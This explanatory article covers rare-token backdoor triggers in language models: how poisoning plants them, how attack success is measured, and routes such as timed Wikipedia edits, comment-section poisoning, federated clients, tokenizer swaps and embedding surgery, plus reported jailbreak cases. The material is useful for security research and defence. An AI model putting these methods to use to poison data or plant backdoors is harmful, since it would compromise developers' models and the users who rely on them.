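# Rare and Malformed Token Sequences as Backdoor Triggers in Language Models

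## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is its effect measured?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A trigger can in principle be anything the model can read, but attackers and researchers often choose strings that rarely appear in normal text, such as a meaningless pair of letters or an invisible Unicode character.

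*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives a simple example using a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and outputs its confidence that the review is positive. One negative review remarks that "it takes talent to make a lifeless movie" about a thoroughly heinous man. The classifier's confidence that this review was positive was 0.10%. Kurita and colleagues then added only the letters "cf" before "lifeless", which a human reader would take for a typing error, and the confidence rose to 100%. Adding the same two letters to another scathing review raised the confidence from 0.81% to 100%.

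In this example, "cf" is the trigger and the label "positive" is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger produces. Models that write text allow a wider choice of payloads. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger, to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define that word more narrowly in the glossary they compiled for the US standards agency NIST in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They require the trigger to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the payload would keep appearing by accident and make users suspicious.

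Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training examples to change a model's behaviour. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes the procedure for a model that predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die. The attacker takes genuine notes, inserts a trigger such as "mn" or "cf", changes the label from death to survival (or the reverse), and mixes the altered notes with untouched ones. A model trained on the mixture learns the medical task from the untouched notes and learns to associate the trigger with the false label from the altered ones. Attackers can also use poisoning for other purposes, such as making a model worse at everything, which any accuracy test would show. An attacker with access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also tamper with them, as Kurita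 and colleagues did.

An attacker plants a backdoor while the model is being trained. Other attacks leave training alone and look for inputs on which an honestly trained model already goes wrong. One example is the adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker finds by search and adds to a prompt. The two can look alike from the outside, since in both cases an odd string leads to bad behaviour. But a backdoor attacker chooses the string first and uses training to make it work, rather than searching for one that already does. A backdoor attack therefore requires access to the training and later to the input.

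The idea of a backdoor trigger comes from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to identify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Vassilev and colleagues count this as the first backdoor poisoning attack, and Kurita and colleagues used a text version of it as the baseline for their own attack.

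### From text to tokens to vectors

Rare strings should make good triggers because of how text gets into a model. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single bytes, and gives each one a number. Most recent models use byte-pair encoding for this, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). In the byte-level version, the vocabulary starts as the 256 possible values of a byte. A program then goes through a large body of text, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and starts counting again. After tens of thousands of rounds, most common English words have their own token, and rarer ones remain in pieces. A byte-level tokenizer can process any text, because all text can be represented as bytes.

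*Supernova* (2025) describes three steps for encoding new text: converting it to UTF-8 bytes, applying the learned merges in the order the tokenizer learned them, and returning the resulting token numbers. Suppose a toy tokenizer with only two merges encodes the string "new cf". The first merge joins "n" and "e" into token 256, and the second joins "ne" and "w" into token 257. Single bytes keep the numbers 0 to 255.

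| Step | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Bytes of "new cf" | 110, 101, 119, 32, 99, 102 |
| After the first merge | 256, 119, 32, 99, 102 |
| After the second merge | 257, 32, 99, 102 |

The toy tokenizer encodes the frequent word as one token. The space is a separate token (32), and "cf" remains two tokens (99 and 102) because the tokenizer has no merge for it. A real tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows, and it may well have a single token for "cf".

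The toy case also shows that a rare string can consist entirely of common tokens. The letters "c" and "f" are common in English, but their combination is unusual. In other cases the token itself is rare, because some vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in training. Merging bytes can also produce tokens that hold only part of a character.

The model next replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token at the model's input. The embeddings sit in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry, so for "new cf" the toy model looks up rows 257, 32, 99 and 102. The model that *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in each row, so its table holds about 38.6 million numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with similar uses end up with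 similar rows. For example, when the demo compares one token's row with all the others by dot product (multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up), "her", "hers", "herself" and "she" score highest.

The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. The layers combine information from different positions in the text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token or, in a classifier, for every label. A trigger therefore reaches the network as one or a few extra vectors, and poisoning must train the network to produce the payload reliably when those vectors are present.

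### The stages of training

A classifier like the one for film reviews goes through two stages, general training on a large amount of text and then fine-tuning on labelled examples of its task. A chatbot goes through more. Vassilev and colleagues describe the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model:

- In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web and of low quality.
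- In supervised fine-tuning it does the same exercise on a much smaller and better set of examples, which show how an ideal assistant would answer.
- In preference training people compare answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.
- In reinforcement learning the chatbot writes answers of its own, and training makes the answers that score well with the reward model more likely.

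Each training stage has its own data, and anyone who can alter that data may be able to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues list earlier work that planted backdoors through pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and the human comparisons.

### Four rates and a worked example

Gu and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as two conditions. They assume the user will accept a model only if it reaches a certain accuracy on held-out data, so the backdoored model must reach that accuracy. On inputs that contain the trigger, its output must also differ from an honestly trained model's. No single number measures both conditions, and researchers usually report several.

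In an invented example, somebody has backdoored a film-review classifier with the trigger "cf" and the payload "positive", and a tester has 300 reviews. The tester inserts "cf" into the first 100, 50 negative and 50 positive. The classifier labels all 50 positive reviews and 40 of the 50 negative ones as positive. The tester leaves the next 100 unchanged, and the classifier labels 93 of them correctly. The last 100 are all negative and contain "cg", a string similar to the trigger. The classifier labels 12 of them positive.

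| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered inputs that show the payload ÷ all triggered inputs | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Label flip rate | triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model moves into it ÷ all triggered inputs from outside the target class | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Clean accuracy | clean inputs with the correct output ÷ all clean inputs | 93 ÷ 100 = 93% |
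| Near-trigger accuracy | near-trigger inputs on which the payload stays away ÷ all near-trigger inputs | 88 ÷ 100 = 88% |

The attack success rate is ten points higher than the label flip rate because half of the triggered reviews were already positive, and these are counted as successes. Kurita and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting their triggers only into inputs from outside the target class, which makes the two rates equal.

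Classifiers make mistakes even without a backdoor. In the film-review experiment, an unpoisoned model classified 4.2% of the negative reviews with trigger words as positive. A reported label flip rate is therefore most informative alongside the same rate for a clean model. The 12 near-trigger failures in the example need the same comparison, because some may be ordinary errors unrelated to "cg". The size of the test also matters, because a rate of 90% on 100 inputs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

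A useless attack can also have a perfect attack success rate. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything scores 100% on the first two measures, but its clean accuracy would be 50% on an evenly split test, and its near-trigger accuracy on negative reviews would be zero. Clean accuracy shows whether the backdoor would get past a user who checks the model. Near-trigger accuracy shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger, which matters to an attacker who doesn't want the payload to appear by chance and to a defender who is trying to guess the trigger.

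The definitions change slightly for models that generate text. In their experiment with the switch to German, Souly and colleagues count an output without the trigger as correct if the model stays in its original language, regardless of the text's quality. Their "clean accuracy" is therefore narrower than task accuracy, and they ran standard benchmarks separately to check that the model had kept its general abilities. It is also harder to check whether the payload appeared when the payload is compliance with a harmful request rather than a label, because compliance is a matter of judgement. Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge compliance, so their success rates for that payload depend partly on how well GPT-4o grades.

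### When the payload is gibberish

Gibberish comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no count fits it badly. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

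If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Fluent prose has low perplexity, while a string of random tokens has a very high one.

Souly and colleagues had their models continue passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They treat an attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50. A rise from 15 to 240 would easily count, for example, but a rise from 15 to 40 would not. The threshold is a judgement about where the text becomes noticeably worse and doesn't follow from the formula. Comparing against the same model without the trigger matters more than the exact threshold, since a small or half-trained model writes poor text anyway.

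A backdoor that produces gibberish would let an attacker make a model useless wherever the trigger appears. Researchers also often use gibberish in experiments because they can measure it before training is finished. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it will continue a harmful request with or without a trigger. To measure a backdoor that unlocks compliance, researchers would therefore have to complete every training run, including the safety training that teaches the model to refuse. Gibberish and a sudden change of language are out of place at every stage, so Souly and colleagues could track those two backdoors during pretraining.

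## Who could plant such a trigger, and who would set it off?

Planting a trigger and setting it off are separate problems, because someone who can tamper with a model's training may not be able to supply its input later. For example, someone who comments on blogs might get text into the training data of several language models without ever learning which ones. A contractor who poisons a hospital's classifier may never get to write the notes it classifies. A rare string helps more with planting a trigger than with setting it off.

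### Text on the public web

The attacker with the least access can only publish text and hope that it ends up in a pretraining dataset. Almost anyone can do this, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that such an attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer, the rest of its training data or the format in which users will talk to it. So the attacker can't test the attack on the real model or predict how its tokenizer will split the trigger. A rare string partly makes up for this, because nearly every document in the dataset that contains it will come from the attacker.

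Most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could do this. One way is to buy expired domains. The makers of large captioned-image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve different images from the same addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M for $60. The buyer can't change the captions, but the attack can still work. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of cases. This attack didn't use a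 trigger. The makers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which let users detect changed files.

Wikipedia matters more for language models. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders don't read the live site. They use official snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month, and a snapshot keeps whatever it finds. An attacker therefore wants to edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it. This moment is easy to predict, since the software works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace:

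predicted time for an article ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the last Wikipedia snapshot reached an article five hours after the snapshot began, the next one will reach it after about five hours too. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could use this pattern to time an edit to within an hour on average. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers combined the distributions of timing errors and reversion delays, article by article, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

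The 6.5% figure is the chance that a well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues expect that edit limits and address blocks would keep anyone from altering that much of the encyclopedia. They also picked the best timing in hindsight and, for ethical reasons, tested nothing on the live site. On the other hand, they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article. A backdoor would need far less than 6.5% of the encyclopedia. If 250 documents are enough, as Souly and colleagues found in their experiments, an attacker with a 6.5% chance per edit needs roughly 3,800 well-timed edits. Smaller editions can be easier targets because their snapshots run faster and more predictably. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

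Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern pretraining set. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly released one, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked instead at comment sections, where an attacker can leave text on thousands of unrelated websites, and followed that text through each step on its way to the training data:

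- They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most open pretraining datasets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- In saved copies of such pages they replaced the comments with poison, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The program that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of these.
- Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rule-based filters for things like length and repetition. A language filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept 5.5%.

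Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Their formula gives about 190,000, but this includes pages without a comment section. An attacker who skipped those would post only about 6,300 comments.

The real number is probably higher, because only about 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators. The route does matter. They also examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no advertisement text, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

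A rare trigger may be less likely than the text around it to survive into the training data, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to 300 documents that contained a nonsense trigger and a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of them and the trigger in only 6.7%. The rewriting model presumably removed the trigger as if it were a typing error.

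Ordinary filters penalize a rare-word trigger much less. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 445 film reviews, with and without such a trigger, through reconstructions of three published filtering pipelines. The trigger made no difference to how many survived. In a separate test it lowered the survival rate by 3.4 percentage points, entirely because of a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines omit. These results only compare the same reviews with and without the trigger, so they don't show that a short review has a good chance of getting through.

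Zhang and colleagues also found that planted text does reach training data. Some opponents of AI run services that feed bad text to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate mistakes, and Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, and one Nepenthes page from 2025 ended up in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. However, these services weren't designed to teach models a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on their output.

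### Fine-tuning and preference data

A contractor who writes example answers, or a stranger who uploads a fine-tuning dataset, can plant a trigger more directly. They know the task and the format, and their examples go into a much smaller dataset. But they usually can't choose the base model or the other examples, they can't stop the developer from training further, and someone may review their work. A rare trigger helps them because clean examples won't contradict it, but a reviewer could notice a strange word that appears in a few hundred prompts.

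The contractor can also plant the trigger through preference data, by adding it to some prompts and marking the harmful answer as the better one. Later training then rewards compliance whenever the trigger is present. Filters built for web text do little to stop this. Zhang and colleagues put 2,000 examples from such an attack through their pipelines, and the share that survived differed from that of clean versions by at most 6.4 percentage points in either direction.

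A backdoor can do more harm when the model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

### One participant in federated training

In federated training the data stays where it is. A server sends the current model to several participants, called clients, which might be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. With m clients in a round and a server learning rate η, the simplest version is

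new model = old model + η × (1/m) × Σ (client's model − old model)

A malicious client can return any changes it likes, but the averaging should dilute them. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) found that rare words get around much of this protection. Suppose ten clients take part, η is 1, and one client is an attacker who trains only the embedding of the trigger "cf", moving it by some vector d. The nine honest clients have no text containing "cf", so they barely change its embedding, and the average moves by about d/10. This weakens the attack, but the other clients do little to counteract the change, and the attacker can add to it in a later round. If the trigger were "film", the other nine would also be adjusting its embedding to suit their own data.

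The attacker sees the shared model whenever the server selects them, but can't control when that happens or how other participants change the rest of the network. An embedding that works now may fail after fifty more rounds. Yoo and Kwak therefore trained it against several past versions of the shared model at once, which made it more robust to these changes.

In Yoo and Kwak's experiments, 100 clients trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with ten taking part in each round. When attackers made up 1% of clients, the model put between 86.9% and 98.4% of triggered news texts in the attacker's chosen category, depending on how unevenly the topics were spread across clients. For film reviews, an attacker share of 0.1% was enough for a success rate above 90%. Because 0.1% of 100 clients is less than one client, Yoo and Kwak simulated this share by letting one attacker join at long intervals,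 so the result represents a larger network in which the attacker rarely takes part.

### A published model, or only its tokenizer

An attacker who publishes a whole model has the most control. They choose the poison, see the weights and can measure the attack success rate before release. Publishing a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model while its original weights stay fixed, gives the same control on a smaller scale. The publisher can't decide who downloads the file, what they train it on next or which inputs they give it. A rare trigger is a clear advantage here because the downloader's test data and any further fine-tuning data almost certainly lack it.

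Poisoning a model needn't cost much either. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a 2026 demonstration by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear. She used ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

An attacker can even plant a trigger without changing the model's weights. A model comes with a tokenizer, whose dictionary gives each token the number that the model uses to look up its embedding. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes TFLexAttack, which alters only this dictionary. If the attacker swaps the numbers of two words, the model receives one word whenever a user writes the other. In the paper's example, a sentence calls Joe Biden one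 of the most unpopular presidents in US history. With the altered dictionary, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence positive, and a translation system renders "unpopular" as "popular" in Chinese. Another version of the attack inserts an extra token beside the trigger, which causes a program that picks out names to miss "Joe Biden".

Huang and colleagues use embeddings to choose replacements for a group of trigger words. They average the triggers' vectors, find a word with the opposite meaning, and collect that word's nearest neighbours. They then pair triggers with replacements to maximise the total distance between each trigger and its replacement. They tested the attack on nine language models and three tasks: sentiment classification, name recognition and translation.

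This attacker needs a copy of a public model and hardly any computing power, but no training data. The result isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because nobody has trained anything into the model. The attacker can make the model misread a word but can't add a new behaviour. A swap also changes the meaning of the other word. A rare trigger brings little benefit here, because there is no learned association for later training to erase, and the attack is most useful on words that people already write, such as a politician's name.

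### Setting it off

A rare string almost never turns up by accident, which keeps the backdoor hidden but means that somebody has to put it in. (Some of the strings that researchers use are less rare than they look. "Cf." is a standard abbreviation in scholarly writing, so a classifier with the trigger "cf" might misfire on a footnote.)

The simplest way to set off the trigger is for the attacker to type it. This makes sense if the attacker is a user who wants something from the model, such as an answer it would otherwise refuse, but not if the payload is gibberish, which would only spoil the attacker's own conversation. Typing the trigger also works on systems that judge submitted text. Yoo and Kwak give the example of a news recommender that promotes any article containing the trigger, so the attacker only has to upload articles. Spam filters and content-moderation systems can be attacked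 in the same way.

To harm another user, the attacker must get the trigger into that person's session. They could hide it in a web page, a shared document or a code repository that the model will read, or persuade people to paste a prompt that contains it. This is much less certain to work. Hu and colleagues put a rare string into material such as support tickets and log files. Their largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of the tasks, compared with 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path already in the user's request.

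An attacker who can put text in a model's input could simply write instructions there and hope the model obeys. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no poisoning, so a planted trigger is worth the extra work mainly where the model ignores such instructions or a filter removes them. A short string of odd characters gives a filter less to recognise than a sentence asking for a download.

If the trigger is made of ordinary words, users will set it off themselves by typing them, but the backdoor is somewhat harder to keep secret. A trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack in which fine-tuning the model sets off the backdoor and another in which the trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation.

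### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker planted a trigger in a deployed model's training data and then used it. Of the cases that come up in discussions of poisoning, the closest involves DeepSeek's R1 model. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, reports that a jailbreak prompt worked on R1 without an internet connection, and attributes this to training on a public collection of jailbreaks. But jailbreaks often work on models that weren't trained on them. To confirm 0DIN's explanation, someone would have to find the collection in DeepSeek's training data, and preferably compare R1 with a version trained without it.

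The security company Lakera describes a case that looks more like a backdoor. Typing "!Pliny", a reference to a well-known writer of jailbreaks, was supposedly enough to remove the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. Lakera says the "likely cause" was training on jailbreak prompts from X. Even if this is right, the association may have formed from social-media posts without anyone planning it.

Other supposed cases probably didn't involve training. A 2025 jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used the model's search tool to fetch text planted online months before, according to its creator, as The Stack reported, though some observers called it an example of poisoned training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating contest on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. That is too soon for a new round of pretraining,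 so the chatbots most likely found the page through a search.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their expired-domain attack on two image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only serving advertisements. This does not rule out a hidden case, because victims of a backdoor that responds only to a rare string would have very little to report.

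| What the attacker can alter | How the trigger could reach the model | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The attacker types it or places it in something the model reads | Carlini and colleagues and Graf and colleagues on getting text into datasets; Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues on training with poisoned text |
| Fine-tuning or preference data | The attacker types it, or places it where a coding agent will read it | Souly and colleagues on fine-tuning; Zhang and colleagues on filtering preference data, without training a model |
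| One client's updates in federated training | The attacker uploads content that contains it | Yoo and Kwak |
| A published model or adapter | The attacker types it, places it, or persuades a user to paste it | Kurita and colleagues; Paxton-Fear's demonstration, in Digital Trends |
| The tokenizer's dictionary | Users write an ordinary word or name | Huang and colleagues |

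## Why do rare words flip a text classifier so reliably?

A rare word makes a good trigger for two reasons. While a model trains on poisoned data, no clean example contradicts the link between the word and the payload. Later training on clean data hardly changes the word's embedding. Neither reason requires the word to be rare in the language as a whole, and researchers have built working triggers from dates, company names and even "the".

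### How training changes a word's vector

For each number in a model, training calculates how a small change would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. This quantity is the gradient, and training moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for one batch of examples at a time. The model looks up only the embedding rows for tokens in the text, so the gradient for the row of token v is

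gradient for row v = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ, over the positions i in the batch where the token is v

Here L is the loss and xᵢ is the vector that enters the network at position i. If no text in the batch contains v, the sum is empty, so the gradient is zero and the row does not change.

A word's embedding row can still change at steps where the word is absent. Many training set-ups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step. Adam, the usual optimiser, also averages recent gradients, so a row keeps moving for a while after its word has appeared, though this averaging does not affect a word that never appears.

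Output vectors are a bigger exception. A model that predicts text has a second table, with one vector for each token it could produce. At every position, the gradient for token v's output vector is (p − y) × h, where p is the probability the model gives to v, y is 1 if v comes next and 0 otherwise, and h is the network's final vector at that position. Since p is never exactly zero, each training step slightly changes even the rarest token's output vector. Some models use the same table for input and output, so the input embedding changes too. BERT, the model in most of the early backdoor experiments, shares its table this way during pretraining. A classifier built on BERT drops the word-prediction layer, so this exception doesn't apply during fine-tuning.

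### A common word and a rare one

Suppose a clean dataset has 10,000 film reviews. The word "film" appears in 1,000 of them, half positive and half negative, and "cf" appears in none. An attacker adds 50 negative reviews, mislabels them as positive, and puts the trigger in each. Later, a user fine-tunes the poisoned model on the 10,000 clean reviews for three passes in batches of 32, or 938 batches in total.

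| | Trigger "film" | Trigger "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviews with the word | 500 positive, 500 negative | none |
| After the attacker adds 50 | 550 positive, 500 negative | 50 positive, 0 negative |
| Share labelled positive | 52.4% | 100% |
| Later clean batches that change its vector | about 906 of 938 | 0 of 938 |

A classifier that looked only at this one word would learn the shares in the third row, so "film" would barely change its prediction and "cf" would determine it. A real classifier reads the whole review, but the rest of the text in the 50 poisoned reviews is negative and doesn't fit their labels. The network could fit those labels by memorising all 50 reviews separately or by learning one rule about "cf".

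The last row follows from the roughly 3.4% chance (0.9³²) that no review in a batch of 32 contains "film". Weight decay has little effect on the vector for "cf". With a common learning rate of 0.00002 and a common decay of 0.01, the vector would end up about 0.02% shorter and point in the same direction.

The embedding for "film" moves less than its number of updates suggests, because many of the updates cancel out. *Fine-mixing* (2022) treats fine-tuning as a random walk in which the distance a word's embedding moves from its starting point grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Under this model, the embedding of a word that appears 10,000 times moves only about four times as far as that of a word that appears ten times.

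### Poisoning a model that somebody else will fine-tune

Kurita and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a pretrained model and wants its backdoor to survive a victim's fine-tuning on clean data. If L_P is the poisoning loss (low when triggered texts get the target label) and FT(θ) stands for the weights after the victim has fine-tuned θ, the attacker is looking for

θ_P = the θ that minimises L_P(FT(θ))

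Fine-tuning searches for the weights that minimise the victim's loss, L_FT, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another, which ordinary gradient descent can't solve directly. A simple alternative is to ignore the victim's fine-tuning and minimise L_P alone. This is plain poisoning, the text version of the attack by Gu and colleagues, but the victim's training may undo the attacker's.

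Kurita and colleagues instead looked at what the victim's first step does to the poisoning loss. With learning rate η, the change is approximately

change in L_P ≈ −η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ marks a gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Take a model with two weights, where ∇L_P is (1, 2) and ∇L_FT is (3, −2). The product is 3 − 4 = −1, so with η = 0.1 the victim's step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1. The two gradients are partly opposed, and whatever helps the victim's task hurts the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimises

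L_P + λ × max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the gradients oppose each other. It steers the attacker toward weights where the victim's training does not weaken the backdoor and may strengthen it. The formula covers only one training step, whereas a victim takes thousands, so only an experiment could show whether this approximation was good enough. An attacker without the victim's data also has to estimate ∇L_FT from a similar dataset.

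Their second technique, embedding surgery, relies directly on the rare word's vector staying undisturbed. The attacker trains a simple word-counting classifier to find ten words associated with the target label, favouring frequent words because they are more likely to mean the same in other datasets. For film reviews, the ten included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", and also "7", presumably from reviewers' scores. The attacker then averages the ten words' vectors, taken from a model fine-tuned on clean data, and replaces the trigger's vector with this average before the poisoning starts, so that "cf" resembles a blend of words of praise to the network.

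The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Each appears in a large collection of books used to pretrain BERT, but fewer than 5,000 times. Kurita and colleagues put one trigger into each film-review sentence, three into each social-media post and 30 into each email, to allow for the length of the texts. The next table gives label flip rates for film reviews after the victim had fine-tuned BERT, with clean accuracy in brackets. A clean model had 92.9% accuracy.

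| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With the penalty | Penalty and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100% (91.5%) | 100% (93.1%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% (83.1%) | 99.8% (92.7%) | 100% (92.2%) |
| Yelp reviews | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.4%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| Amazon reviews | 100% (91.4%) | 100% (92.2%) | 100% (92.4%) |

The contrast between 14.5% and 99.8% comes from only one row. With Yelp or Amazon data, plain poisoning did just as well as the new method. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the test on another model, XLNet, plain poisoning reached 94.9% with IMDb data but only 50.5% with Yelp. Plain poisoning therefore often works but sometimes fails unpredictably, and the penalty mainly made it reliable.

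Other tasks were harder. For offensive posts, plain poisoning with data from a different source flipped 74.2% or 79.5%, depending on the source, while the full method flipped 96.7% or 100%. For spam, plain poisoning flipped about 97% of emails but cut the filter's F1 score (a measure that combines missed spam and false alarms) from 99.0 to 41.0. The full method kept the score at 98.8 but flipped only 57.8%. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains very strong signals, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers, which a few trigger words can't easily outweigh.

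They also tested the exception for weight decay. Adding a small amount left the flip rate at 100%, but raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 lowered the flip rate to 65.0%.

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate weakens the backdoor even when the trigger's vector hardly moves. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, explain that fine-tuning still changes the layers that process the vector. Those layers connect the trigger to the payload, so changing them can break the connection even if the vector is intact. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.0001, plain poisoning with the victim's own data flipped only 12.0% of film reviews and the penalty method 18.0%, compared with 8.9% for a clean model.

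Kurita and colleagues also tested the effect of the vector alone by performing embedding surgery without poisoning, then fine-tuning with the higher learning rate and smaller batches. The triggers flipped 38.6% of negative reviews, compared with 6.3% for a clean model and 63.1% for the full method. This seems plausible, since adding "great" to a scathing review would also change some verdicts but not most.

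### Changing a single vector

An average of ten positive words is only a guess at what the trigger's vector should be. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, used training to find a better one and left every other number in the model alone. In BERT this means changing 768 numbers out of about 110 million. Their procedure starts from a classifier that already works:

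1. Take a batch of sentences, insert the trigger at random positions and set every label to the target.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the trigger's row only, and move that row.
3. Rescale the row to its original length, so that it doesn't stand out as unusually large.
4. Repeat with new batches, then write the finished row into the published model.

If an attack changes only the trigger token's row in the embedding table, the altered model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on text without the trigger, because it never reads the changed row. Plain poisoning can change the outputs on such text, because it changes weights that every input passes through.

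The guarantee applies to tokens rather than words. If a tokenizer splits the trigger into pieces that other words contain, changing a piece will affect those words too. Real text may also contain the trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 93.58% to 93.57% on IMDb and from 97.03% to 97.00% on Amazon reviews, probably because a few reviews included the token. In a text-generating model that shares its input and output embedding tables, the guarantee would fail altogether, because the changed row would slightly alter that token's probability everywhere.

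Clean accuracy is preserved automatically, so the attacker doesn't need data from the victim's task. Yang and colleagues trained the vector on 20,000 Wikipedia passages with the trigger inserted, all labelled with the target class. They measured attack success only on inputs from outside that class, so it is a label flip rate. The success rate was 100% on short film-review sentences, 98.6% on IMDb and 99.9% on Amazon. Plain poisoning with the same Wikipedia text reached 98.9% on IMDb, but it reduced clean accuracy there to 50.1%, about chance level.

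A vector trained on short passages worked less reliably on long ones. When trained on film-review sentences of about ten words, it flipped only 73.1% of Amazon reviews, which average nearly 80 words. In a longer text, one trigger has to outweigh more evidence. Training on longer Wikipedia passages solved the problem.

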